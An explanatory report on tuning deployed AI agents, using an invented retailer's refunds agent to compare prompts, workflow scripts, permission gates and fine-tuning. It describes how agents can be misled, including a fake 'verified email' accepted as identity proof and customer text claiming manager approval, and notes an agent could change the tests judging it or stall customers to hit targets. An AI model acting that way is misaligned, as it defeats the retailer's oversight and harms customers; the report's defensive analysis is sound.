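# Tuning deployed AI agents: adjustable controls, introspection and the risks of changing what is not understood

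## What it means to tune an agent that is already at work

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task in several steps, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. A chatbot can answer a question about a shop's refund policy, but an agent can also look up the order, check it against the policy, issue the refund and write to the customer. Tuning an agent means changing how it behaves once it is in service, such as how strict, quick or careful it is, or how readily it passes a case to a person. A control is anything an organisation can set for that purpose.

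Many large companies now have agents to tune. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue said their companies were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%.

Fewer organisations claim to have mature oversight. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 21% of 3,235 business and technology leaders said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, with, for example, clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, live monitoring, and records of the full chain of its actions. The leaders were rating their own companies in August and September 2025, when only 23% of those companies used agents even moderately, so many of the 79% without a mature model had little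 to govern yet. The result was similar in McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), which used a different measure. About 30% of some 500 organisations reached level three or higher, out of four, on governance and controls for agents. In a later Deloitte survey of 501 American respondents whose organisations were all at least piloting agents, 70% named an inability to trust and govern agents as an obstacle to scaling.

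In an invented example, a retailer runs an agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a month. It pays 7,000 of them, refuses 2,000 and sends 1,000 to staff. It can read orders, write to customers and pay refunds of up to €100 without asking anyone.

### The parts of an agent

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the usual definition as an equation: agent = model + harness. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools, and carries out its actions.

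The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, fixed by training. To process a text, a computer cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, each with its own weights. The intermediate results are called activations. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are the same for every customer, but the activations depend on the text being processed. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, and steering changes the activations as the model runs. Neither set of numbers can be read like a program, so nobody can search the weights for the line that makes an agent refuse refunds on worn shoes.

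*Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that the same input can produce different outputs, because the software draws tokens at random, and that the model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, because its weights do not change in use. If the refunds agent appears to remember a customer, the harness has stored notes and put them back into the text.

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) divide the harness into eight components in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. The table follows their division but adds the model and merges two components that govern the course of a run into one row. Their evidence comes from coding agents, and they call the extension to other kinds of work a hypothesis, but the scheme fits a refunds agent fairly well.

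| Part | In the refunds agent | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model the retailer rents | Switch to another model, or fine-tune this one |
| Standing instructions, including the system prompt | "Be courteous. Follow the refund policy below." | Add a sentence about long-standing customers |
| Context and memory | The order record, the conversation, notes on earlier claims | Show the agent two years of purchases instead of one |
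| Tools | Order lookup, email, payment | Add a tool that offers store credit |
| Permissions | Refunds up to €100 go through; larger ones wait for staff | Lower the limit to €50 |
| Sandbox (the technical boundary around the agent) | The agent can reach the order system but not payroll | Cut off access to the open internet |
| Planning and running | The order of steps, retries, time limits | Require a second look at the policy before any refusal |
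| Checks and records | A log of every lookup, message and payment | Compare each payment with the order before closing the case |

The system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before every conversation or task, is the part people change most casually, and it is easy to mistake for a rule. Gertler and colleagues insist that such guidance is context the model sees, and that a mandatory check has to sit outside the model's discretion. If the retailer writes "never refund more than €100 without approval" into the system prompt, large unapproved refunds become less likely. A permission gate, which is a check in the payment code, stops them whatever the model outputs, as long as the code is correct and there is no other route to the money. Organisations seem to appreciate the difference. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) describes interviews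 with practitioners in 25 organisations, none of which reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work up to a set point and then require a person's approval.

Changing the harness can make a large difference even when the model stays the same, on the evidence that Gertler and colleagues collect, though some of the striking numbers are weak evidence. One model solved 2% of a set of 50 mobile programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another, but that is one task against six, and nobody equalised the computing effort. In a stronger comparison on 169 programming tasks, a single package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. The harness can also affect safety. OpenAI reported from preliminary experiments that its models' measured tendency to break into systems outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold under a production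 harness and system prompt, compared with its research set-up. This is a developer's own result on one evaluation, but it suggests that an organisation can alter an agent's conduct a great deal without changing the model's weights.

### Who can reach which part

Four parties can change how the refunds agent behaves.

The laboratory that trained the model controls the weights. It can release a new version, withdraw an old one, and decide what to expose to customers. A retailer that rents a model over the internet typically sends and receives text without seeing the weights or activations.

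The vendor of the agent platform controls most of the harness. IBM, which sells this kind of product, describes in *What is an agent control plane?* a layer above the agents that routes requests, enforces permissions, applies policies before actions run, and keeps versions and logs. The vendor also decides how much of this its customers can see. According to *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), commercial products may offer memory settings but do not often give complete control over the underlying memory system or a full view of it. The vendor may be the laboratory that made the model, since several laboratories sell harnesses for their own models.

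The deploying organisation, here the retailer, writes the system prompt, connects the tools, sets the permissions and picks a model from those on offer. Some laboratories also sell fine-tuning as a service. If the retailer runs a model with published weights on its own machines, it can access all of the model, including its activations, but also has to maintain it.

The user has the least formal control over the agent, supplying only the request, any attached documents and perhaps a few preferences. For the refunds agent, the user is the customer. But the customer's words enter the same stream of text as the retailer's instructions, so a user can sometimes influence the agent more than anyone intended. Gertler and colleagues cite a reported vulnerability in a coding product connected to a database, where text from outside users passed through the same workflow as trusted commands and could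 take effect with the agent's own authority.

The retailer, then, answers to its customers for an agent of which it controls perhaps half, and the other half can change under it.

### Why the job does not end

Some reasons for retuning come from the business. The retailer decides to keep more of its regular customers and wants the agent to give them the benefit of the doubt. After the holidays, more requests involve unwanted gifts without receipts, which the people who wrote the system prompt in June did not have in mind. Prices rise, and far more orders exceed the €100 limit that once covered most of them, so they go to staff.

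Other changes occur when laboratories replace the underlying model. A system prompt that someone adjusted over months to suit one model is not guaranteed to have the same effect on its successor. Models and harnesses are also not fully interchangeable, because laboratories train models with particular harnesses, as Gertler and colleagues note.

The harness changes even faster. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tracked five open-source harnesses for coding agents that averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They then ran 35 successive releases of one harness on the same 50 programming tasks, using the same model each time. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. In one session shown in the paper, an update installed itself without any action by the user.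 Users notice when an agent gets worse after an update, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that they typically blame the model.

The software behind a refunds agent on a commercial platform may well change less often than an open-source coding tool does. Still, a retailer that has made no changes itself cannot assume that the software has stayed the same.

### Neither a program nor an employee

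In a conventional program, a setting has a specified effect. If the payment code holds a limit of €100 and someone changes it to €50, a programmer can find every line that uses the number and work out what will happen to a refund of €70. The refunds agent's permission gate works this way. But if the retailer adds "be generous with long-standing customers" to the system prompt, no document specifies how that sentence will affect a €70 refund. It might raise approvals for regular customers by 5% or by 30%. It might also make the agent more generous to a new customer who claims to be an old one. The agent's parts also interact. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* describes an agent that, within one task, uses a stored memory to word a search, picks up signals from the results, and combines these with associations learned in training. The retailer can find out what its sentence does by trying it on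 many cases, several times each because the same case can turn out differently from run to run.

Employees are unpredictable too, but companies can manage them partly because managers can explain the reason for a change. A refunds clerk who knows that the store is losing regulars to a competitor can work out how to handle a case the new policy doesn't mention, and a good clerk will object that the policy rewards people who return everything. The retailer can put the same reason in the agent's system prompt, and this may well help, but the reason then works as more text in the input. The model will not carry it over to the next conversation unless the harness supplies it again, and an agreeable reply is not evidence that the agent will apply the reason as the manager intended.

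BCG (2025), announcing a joint report with MIT Sloan Management Review, said that agents require both the methods companies use for staff and those they use for equipment. This describes the problem fairly but leaves open which method to trust when the two disagree, for instance when the agent's explanation of a refusal does not match the log.

### Two ways of asking why

For an organisation, introspection means any way of finding out why an agent behaves as it does. It covers two quite different activities.

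One method is inspection by people, who read the trace, the stored record of the agent's steps, tool calls and outputs on a task. They can also rerun the task with something removed. *Inference after coding agents* explains that this works because the model keeps nothing between runs. Someone who restores the same starting files and instructions, and keeps the model and harness fixed, gets a new sample from the same process. The retailer can run one disputed request a hundred times with the sentence about long-standing customers and a hundred times without it, which no manager could do with a clerk. People with access to the activations can also look for patterns inside the model that accompany a given behaviour.

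The other is self-report, where someone asks the agent to explain what it did. This takes almost no effort and produces a fluent answer. Suppose the refunds agent has refused a customer and, when asked why, answers that the purchase fell outside the 30-day window. That explanation is plausible but wrong, because the trace shows that the order lookup failed and returned no date.

Engineers already distrust agents' reports of their own results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that verification must compare the observed state with the objective, rather than ask the same model whether it believes it succeeded. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) also recommends detecting gaps between what an agent claims and the real state. This advice works well for checking whether an agent paid a refund, because the payment system has the answer. It works less well for finding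 out why an agent refused a request, because no database stores the true reason, although a trace can rule out some reasons, as with the failed lookup.

### Can an organisation tune what it does not understand?

A reliable adjustment changes the metric it is meant to change without worsening other important metrics, even on requests that nobody tested beforehand. Can an organisation make such adjustments without knowing why its agent behaves as it does?

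There is a reasonable case for tuning an agent without understanding why a change works, although tests cover only the kinds of request that someone thought to include. Doctors relied on trials and experience to prescribe aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. A retailer can similarly change one sentence of its agent's instructions, measure the effect on a few thousand past requests, and withdraw the change if the results are disappointing. But an agent's model and harness change over time, whereas aspirin stayed the same molecule. A correct explanation also gives some idea of how the agent will handle requests that the tests left out.

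The study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues supports both sides. Every example of degradation that they documented had passed all of the project's automated checks, which tested the code but did not measure the agent's behaviour. Measuring the agent on fixed tasks, with a fixed model, across successive releases exposed the problem without anyone having to look inside the model. But measurement alone showed only that something had got worse. To learn what to repair, the researchers had to trace the shifts to particular changes in the harness.

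"Knowing why" can mean knowing which part of the agent changed its behaviour, or knowing what happens inside the model when it processes that part. The retailer can often identify the part responsible from its own traces and reruns, if its vendor lets it keep the other parts unchanged. It would need the model's activations to see what happens inside, and a company that rents its model usually cannot get them.

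## The controls organisations can set today

A company can change much about how an agent behaves without access to the model's internals. The controls on sale in late 2026 fall into seven kinds: style settings, effort and length settings, written instructions, fixed workflow rules, permission gates, the choice of model and configuration, and fine-tuning. Some influence the model's behaviour, while others block certain actions whatever the model produces. Vendors' screens do not always make clear whether a control influences behaviour or blocks actions.

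### One refund cap, two places to put it

Suppose a customer asks the refunds agent for €140. The retailer wants a person to approve any refund over €100, and it can put that rule in the system prompt or the payment system.

When the rule is in the system prompt, it reaches the model as text alongside everything the customer has written. It makes a €140 refund less likely, but the customer can make one more likely again, for example by claiming that a manager approved it by phone. If 600 requests a month are for more than €100 and the agent follows the rule 99% of the time, it pays six refunds a month that nobody approved.

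In the payment system, the rule is a permission gate. The code checks whether 140 is more than 100 and, because it is, holds the payment for staff to review. The story about the manager makes no difference because the code never reads it.

However, the code enforces only what it checks. After the system holds a €140 payment, the agent may try two payments of €70, and a cap on single payments lets both through, so the retailer needs a cap on the total for each order. Code also cannot enforce "be generous with long-standing customers" until someone decides how many years count as long-standing and how much extra the agent may pay.

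Both versions take only a quick edit to a sentence or a number, and the retailer probably wants both. With the payment check alone, the agent may promise a customer a €140 refund that it can't pay. The sentence in the prompt makes the agent more likely to explain at the start that larger refunds need approval.

### Style, effort and length

ChatGPT has some of the best-known style settings. In December 2025, OpenAI began letting users set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Engadget linked the change to complaints earlier that year that GPT-5 sounded less friendly than the model it replaced.

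The settings were still in place in September 2026, when OpenAI last revised OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the help page that describes them. Turning warmth down should make the tone more neutral while keeping the answer as long and as complete as before. The page promises only that ChatGPT "will try to follow" the chosen style, which is a fair description of a control that asks. It also illustrates each setting with advice on preparing for a job interview. The neutral example recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, while the warm example leaves out both. These are only illustrations, but they are a reason to check whether a change of tone has changed the content too. (Training a model to be warmer is a different operation, with side effects that a later section covers.)

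"Default" can also change. In January 2026, a month after the settings arrived, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI labelled the change a system prompt update, so at least part of ChatGPT's personality seems to come from text given to the model.

Each ChatGPT user sets these characteristics for their own chats, so they would not help the retailer with its refunds agent. Customer service platforms give companies similar settings for the agents they deploy. On Ada, one such platform, the settings cover the agent's personality, message length and description of the company, and a company's own software can change them (Morgan, 2026, *Manage your AI agent with the tools your team already trusts*).

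An effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer one in their programming interfaces, though the names and levels differ. The developer's software sends the chosen level with each request. More reasoning usually takes longer and costs more. The retailer might choose a low level for customers who ask when their money will arrive and a high one for disputed claims.

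The same effort level can give different amounts of reasoning over time and between models. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally shortened the Extended level, so people who had chosen it got less reasoning until OpenAI restored it on 4 February. OpenAI also warns that thinking times are not directly comparable between models, since it tunes each one separately. An organisation that moves to a new model therefore has to choose its effort level again by testing, even if the menu looks the same.

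Organisations can limit the length of an agent's responses with an instruction or a cap on output tokens. The model may not follow an instruction such as "Answer in under 100 words" exactly. A token cap is always enforced, because the software stops generating when the response reaches it. This makes it a good protection against runaway costs, but it can cut a response off mid-sentence, so it is a poor way to keep letters to customers short.

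### Written instructions and procedures

Organisations express most of what they want from an agent as written instructions, and the effect of those instructions depends on where the harness puts them. Kharrat and van Leuken, product managers at Salesforce, describe this in their guide to Agentforce, the company's platform for building agents. An Agentforce agent consists of subagents, each responsible for one kind of job, such as order tracking or returns. Each has a short description, a set of instructions and a list of actions it can take. When a customer writes, the language model picks a subagent in a first call. In a second call, the model receives that subagent's instructions, the descriptions of its actions and the conversation so far, and chooses the next step.

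The first call includes the subagents' names and short descriptions but none of their instructions. If disputed refunds keep going to the order-tracking subagent, the retailer can't fix the routing by rewriting the returns subagent's instructions.

An interface's layout can also mislead builders. In Agentforce, they type instructions into separate boxes, but the platform sends all the instructions to the model together, in no defined order. Kharrat and van Leuken give the example of an agent that schedules job interviews. One box holds an instruction to check when interviewers are free, and the next begins with "Then propose". This fails because it is unclear what "then" refers to, so both steps have to go in the same box.

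The guide recommends five to ten instructions as a rule of thumb, because long lists slow the agent down and can confuse it. Strict wording can also backfire. An agent told not to mention competitors may refuse to answer a customer who asks whether the product works with a competitor's software.

Kharrat and van Leuken advise moving detailed policies out of the instructions and into articles that the agent looks up when it needs them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The retailer's 30-day rule would then be in an article that the policy team can edit, and the instructions would only tell the agent to consult it. This makes the policy easier to maintain, but it still relies on the model to perform the lookup and apply the article correctly.

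For important instructions, the guide suggests words such as "mandatory" and "zero tolerance". These may well help, but in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui, a colleague at Salesforce, scorns relying on such measures. He calls it "doom-prompting" when a team endlessly adjusts its instructions in the hope of a consistency that prompts cannot guarantee.

### Fixed workflow rules

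Mui gives the example of a refund agent that Salesforce tested in early 2025. An engineer typed the deliberately absurd phrase "my very valid and very verified email". The agent, which ran on one of the most capable models of the time, accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund. Salesforce then moved the check into code, so the workflow reaches the refund step only after a verification function returns success.

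This is one anecdote about an old model, from a company that sells the alternative, and a current model might well reject that phrase. But a better model only makes such failures rarer, and a retailer that pays 7,000 refunds a month will still see some. Where code can check whether a rule is met, there is little reason to leave the decision to the model's interpretation.

Kharrat and van Leuken arrange the controls in Agentforce into six levels of determinism, meaning the degree to which the same input leads to the same result:

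1. The model picks freely among the actions, guided only by their descriptions.
2. Written instructions guide the choice.
3. Company data, such as policy articles, supplies the facts.
4. Variables store particular values, such as an order number or the result of an identity check.
5. Some actions run a fixed series of steps in ordinary code.
6. Agent Script, a scripting language, fixes parts of the decision process itself.

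The controls become binding only at level four, although the guide presents the levels as a steady increase in control. At the first three levels, the builder only changes the text that the model receives. At level four, the builder can use a variable as a filter, so that the refund action is unavailable until the identity variable has a value. At level five, code fixes what happens inside an action, but the model generally still decides whether to start it. At level six, a script can also control whether the action starts. It can run the identity check before the model generates any tokens and then select the branch that the case follows.

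The refunds agent could combine these. A script would verify the customer and check the order date, the model would discuss what was wrong with the shoes, and the script would then handle the payment.

Agent Script also shows how hard it can be to tell a request to the model from a binding rule. A builder who does not program can write a rule in plain language, such as "First, check if the order is older than 30 days", and the platform converts it into script. The same sentence in a level-two instruction box goes to the model as text. A manager sees the same English sentence on both screens, but only the version converted to script is binding. Because the conversion is an interpretation, somebody should read the script, which the builder can display next to the plain-language version.

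Kharrat and van Leuken claim a "mathematical guarantee" for identity checks of this kind, but the script can guarantee only that the check runs before the payment, not that the check gives the right result. One of their sample scripts automatically approves loans for customers marked as VIPs, and it would also approve them for anyone marked by mistake. A gate also depends on the accuracy of the variable it reads. If the model fills in "customer verified" from the conversation, the absurd email works again. The guide therefore recommends copying such values directly from the output of an action, without passing them through the model.

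Scripts also have drawbacks. Kharrat and van Leuken warn that a higher level is not always better. One large script covering 500 kinds of IT request would be extremely hard to maintain. They also advise against using a language model at all when every step of a process is already fixed. Mui suggests asking how much interpretation each step allows. Verifying a customer's identity allows none, while asking for an order number in a friendly way allows a lot.

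### Permission gates and approval thresholds

A workflow rule sets the order of an agent's steps, while a permission gate checks each request to a tool, whichever agent or script sends it. Gates are particularly important because agents often work with the access rights of the person they act for. If the refunds agent uses a clerk's login, it can take any action the login allows, including actions no clerk would think of taking.

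In April 2026, the security company Cequence released a product for narrowing these rights. According to Help Net Security's *Cequence Agent Personas bring granular control and governance to enterprise AI agents*, it works on connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Each role gets its own restricted set of tools, so a customer service agent might be able to read customer records but not change them. Cequence's gateway can also limit how often an agent uses a tool, hide certain data, or hold a single call for approval. Cequence says that these controls work the same way with any laboratory's model, and that an update to a role applies immediately to every agent with that role.

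These are launch claims, but the design is sensible. Its one weak point is that an administrator can describe a role in plain language and let the gateway select the tools. The agent is restricted to the tools on the resulting list, but the selection depends on how the gateway interprets the description, and one like "handles refunds and related account questions" could cover much more than the retailer intended.

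An approval threshold sends some of an agent's actions to a person for approval. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes a consumer version from November 2026 called ChatGPT Wallet. Before the agent pays, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent receives a substitute payment credential and never sees the card details. A misleading web page might cause the agent to put the wrong item in the basket, but the purchase still needs the user's approval. At launch, ChatGPT Wallet was available only to some paying subscribers in the United States.

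The protection depends on someone reading each case, which takes time. The retailer's staff receive 1,000 cases a month, which take 50 hours at three minutes each. If lowering the limit from €100 to €50 sent them another 1,500 cases, they would need 75 more hours, or they would start to approve refunds without reading them. The agent would still need their approval, but the retailer would lose most of the benefit.

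### Choosing the model and changing the configuration

Switching to another model can change an agent's behaviour more than any edit to the prompt, but platforms restrict the choice. Kharrat and van Leuken explain that builders on Agentforce can choose between one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model for the main reasoning, and cannot change its settings. They have more freedom with the separate prompts that run as actions, where they can lower the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next token. A low temperature makes both right and wrong answers more repeatable.

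One agent can also use several models. Mui reports that Salesforce uses models much smaller than the leading ones to decide which subagent should take a request. By Salesforce's own figures, these models have roughly 8 to 32 billion weights and make many of the decisions in about 50 milliseconds.

The laboratory decides how long a model stays on the list. In March 2026 OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT, and existing conversations continued automatically on newer ones. Two months later it gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice that it would retire o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. OpenAI said these two retirements did not affect its programming interface, which a business like the retailer would normally use.

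Developers once tended to write the model's name and the prompt into an application's code, so changing either meant releasing a new version. With run-time configuration, the application fetches these values from a separate service as it runs. If someone changes a value there, the agent's next call to the model uses it.

LaunchDarkly, which sells this kind of service for ordinary software, launched a version for agents in May 2026. The company says that changes arrive in under 200 milliseconds, according to Help Net Security's *LaunchDarkly adds real-time controls for AI agents in production*. That is fast enough to switch models or instructions in the middle of a conversation. However, a change can't reverse a refund the agent has already paid, and a badly worded instruction reaches customers as quickly as a good one. The product also includes tools for measuring quality before release and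 for releasing changes gradually. Run-time configuration is only a way of delivering a change, so the agent may still not follow a new instruction in its prompt.

According to Morgan, Ada's customers can connect an AI assistant through MCP and have it edit the refund agent's written procedures and instructions. Ada deliberately delays these edits by collecting them in a change set, a bundle that goes live only when a person promotes it. Before then, the customer can run simulated conversations against the proposed version and compare the old and new configurations. If the live results are disappointing, someone can reverse the whole bundle at once. A log records who or what made each change.

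Going by Morgan's own account, this arrangement has two gaps. First, a person has to promote a change to behaviour, but nobody has to test it beforehand. Second, changes to test cases, metrics and scorecards skip the bundle and take effect immediately, so an assistant that cannot release a new refund procedure by itself could still change the tests that people use to judge it. Morgan advises customers, though, to treat these edits as carefully as any other production setting.

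### Fine-tuning services

In fine-tuning, the customer supplies example requests with the responses it wants, and the service trains the model further on them. This produces a new version with its own name, which the customer's application then calls instead of the original. Collecting and checking the examples usually takes much longer than the training.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it leaves no written instruction that someone can later read, question or delete. But it still doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow a rule. A thousand examples of refunds above €100 waiting for approval would make the agent more likely to wait, but a customer with an unusual story might still get €140 without approval.

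Fine-tuning suits narrow, stable jobs better. The small routing models that Mui describes are fine-tuned, and their task of sorting requests into a handful of categories changes little from month to month. Fine-tuning is a poor way to introduce a holiday returns policy, because the retailer would have to train the model again in January. It is also tied to one base model, so the work starts over when the laboratory retires that model. Models with published weights avoid this problem. According to OpenAI's notes, the company released two in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to customise models on their own infrastructure.

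### What the laboratories keep fixed

Everything an organisation writes for a rented model has to work within limits that the laboratory has set. OpenAI publishes its limits in the Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

- Root rules come only from OpenAI, and no message can override them. Most are prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm.
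- System rules also come only from OpenAI, but it can vary them between products and groups of users.
- Developer instructions come from the company that builds on the model.
- User instructions come from the person in the conversation.
- Guidelines are defaults, such as not swearing, that even the context can override.

OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. The release notes list new guidance on teenagers and false premises, among other things, but no change to these levels.

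The retailer writes at the developer level. What most companies call their system prompt is a developer message in OpenAI's terms. The retailer can restrict the agent to refunds or give it a formal tone, and a customer should not be able to undo either. The retailer cannot override root or system rules, and it may not know all of them, because OpenAI can add system messages that the retailer does not see.

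Some defaults are easier to override than others. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), context alone can change tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI sets a stricter rule for its own consumer products, where personalisation should never override anything above the guideline level. ChatGPT's characteristics are consistent with this rule, since they adjust warmth and emoji use but not factual content. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principle, but does not require it.

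Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default. If a customer attaches a document that reads "refund approved by head office", the model should treat the sentence as information about the document, not as an instruction.

All of this describes trained behaviour, so the levels of authority are not strictly enforced. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a revision of the Spec or teach behaviour inconsistent with it, and no training covers every situation. Alongside the article, OpenAI released a test of how well its models comply. According to OpenAI, it has 596 prompts covering 225 points, an average of fewer than three prompts per point. The test can reveal broad trends, but it can't show how often the model will follow the retailer's own refund rule when a customer is persistent.

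*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's comparable document. It describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. It lists hard constraints, for example that Claude should never provide significant help with a bioweapons attack. According to *Claude's New Constitution*, a blog post for engineers, businesses can adjust tone, the length and format of responses, the range of subjects and, on suitable platforms, the handling of explicit content. This list is second-hand, but it suggests a division much like OpenAI's, with a few fixed prohibitions and a large adjustable area.

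A refunds policy falls almost entirely inside the adjustable area, so the laboratories' limits will rarely stop the retailer from tuning its agent. Those limits also won't enforce the retailer's policy. The table shows how the seven kinds of control would apply to the refunds agent.

| Control | What reaches the model or the code | Who sets it | When it takes effect | Asks or binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
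| Style settings | A preference for tone or format, probably as text | The user in ChatGPT; the retailer on an agent platform | In the replies that follow | Asks |
| Effort and length settings | A level or a token limit sent with the request | The retailer's developers, where the platform allows it; the laboratory decides what each level means | With the next request | Effort levels ask; token limits bind |
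| Written instructions and procedures | Text in the model's input | The retailer | Once published, whenever the harness next includes them | Asks |
| Fixed workflow rules | Conditions and sequences in code | The retailer, with the platform's tools | When the new version goes live | Binds the order of steps, but not the model's choices within a step |
| Permission gates and approval thresholds | A check on each tool call or payment | The retailer's security or payments team | At the next call | Binds, for whatever the code checks |
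| Choice of model and run-time configuration | A different model, or new values for other controls | The retailer, from the options that the platform and laboratory offer | At the next call, or after a person promotes the change | The choice of model binds; other values ask or bind according to the control they set |
| Fine-tuning | Changed weights | The retailer, if the laboratory sells the service or publishes the weights | After collecting examples, training and switching over | Asks |

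## Turning a change of strategy into settings

Managers usually announce a change of strategy in business terms, and someone else has to work out what an agent should do differently. In the invented example, the retailer's managers decide to put profit margin ahead of growth. While the company was pursuing growth, its agent tried to keep customers happy by paying discretionary refunds, which the returns policy did not require, in 18% of the 10,000 requests it handled each month. The managers now want to cut that to 12%, on the condition that the agent's wrongful refusals of refunds the retailer owes, currently 2% of requests, stay below 3%.

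In a typical month, then, the agent pays 7,000 refunds, of which 5,200 are owed and 1,800 are discretionary. It also refuses 2,000 requests, 200 of them by mistake. The change has to cut discretionary refunds by 600 a month and add fewer than 100 mistaken refusals.

### Why "be stricter" fails

The quickest response is to add "be stricter about refunds" to the system prompt. This would probably reduce the number of refunds, but the instruction doesn't distinguish owed refunds from discretionary ones. To satisfy the managers, the agent would have to stop a third of the discretionary refunds but less than 2% of the owed ones.

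The agent could also become stricter without refusing anyone. It might ask for photographs, or for proof of purchase that the retailer already holds, until some customers give up. Refunds would then fall with no extra refusals in the log.

Adding the number does not help. The model cannot follow an instruction to "grant discretionary refunds in 12% of requests" because it handles one request at a time, and the percentage describes a whole month of requests. Someone has to convert the percentage into a rule that the model can apply to a single request.

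### From a percentage to cases

The retailer's staff start by sorting last month's 1,800 discretionary refunds. Of these, 800 were for items returned up to 14 days after the 30-day window closed, 700 were for items returned later than that, and 300 were for worn items or missing packaging. The managers decide to stop refunding items returned more than 14 days late. This would bring discretionary refunds down to 11%, which leaves room for 100 exceptions.

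Staff then write example cases, each with the result they want. They include easy cases to check that the rule works at all and hard ones to find where it might go wrong.

| Request | Wanted result | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Unworn shoes, delivered 38 days ago, customer changed her mind | Discretionary refund | The new rule should leave this group alone |
| Unworn coat, delivered 52 days ago, customer changed his mind | Refuse and offer store credit | An ordinary case for the new rule |
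| Kettle, delivered 52 days ago, no longer heats | Refund | The retailer's policy covers faults for a year, so it owes this one |
| Coat ordered 52 days ago but delivered 25 days ago | Refund | The window runs from delivery |
| Unworn coat, delivered 52 days ago, customer for eight years | Send to staff | The company wants to keep its regulars |
| Order lookup fails, so the agent has no delivery date | Send to staff | A missing date does not make a return late |

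The managers' announcement did not settle cases like that of the eight-year customer, so they decide that staff should handle very late returns from people who have bought from the company for at least five years. About 200 of the 700 requests fit that description, and staff may approve up to half of them.

### What to count

A target measure is the number a change is meant to move. Here it is the share of requests that end in a discretionary refund, including those that staff approve under the new exception. If these were left out, the agent could meet the target by passing its discretionary refunds to staff.

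A guard measure is a number that must not get worse in the meantime. The managers have already named one, mistaken refusals. The retailer also needs a limit on cases sent to staff, which will probably rise from 1,000 to about 1,200 a month, or from 50 hours of work to 60. A third guard measure, abandoned requests, would help show whether the agent asks so many questions that customers give up.

The payment log can supply the target measure if the agent has separate payment actions for owed and discretionary refunds. The two actions need clearly different descriptions. Kharrat and van Leuken warn that a model can confuse actions whose descriptions are close in meaning.

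Mistaken refusals are harder to count because they look like any other refusal in the log. Someone has to compare a random sample of refused requests with the policy, and the sample must be fairly large to tell a rate of 2% from one of 3%. A second language model could do this cheaply, but its verdicts need checking. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model passed 66% of the answers, while a program that checked the same requirements passed 21%. Code should therefore compare the dates, and people should review the disputed faults.

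### Old instructions that pull the other way

The system prompt still contains "be generous with long-standing customers", which someone added during the growth years. If someone types the new rule at the bottom, as would be natural, the agent may well follow the old sentence instead.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different styles for naming a data field, and changed only where each instruction appeared. When both instructions were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When they were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. The models all had published weights, and many were far smaller than those a retailer would rent, so the exact figures may not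 carry over. The retailer should still rewrite or delete the old sentence instead of adding another below it.

A note saying that the new rule takes priority isn't reliable either. Laddha and colleagues also numbered the instructions by priority and told the models that the lowest number took precedence. Reasoning helped some models, but none reached 95% compliance, even with two priority levels.

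Models given two contradictory orders seldom ask which one to follow, as an employee probably would. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposed roles of equal authority, such as helpful and cautious, and set them ordinary tasks. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of cases when asked directly whether the two roles were compatible. While doing the tasks, they stated it in only 22% of their answers and hinted at some tension in another 36%. In 45% of the answers, they followed one role and dropped the other.

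One of the eight pairs is close to the retailer's problem. When the models had to represent both a buyer and a seller, 48% of answers clearly favoured the buyer and 14% the seller. Even among the answers that looked like compromises, 62% leaned towards the buyer. These scores are approximate because another language model assigned them. Still, an agent prompted to serve the customer and protect the margin may not balance the two evenly.

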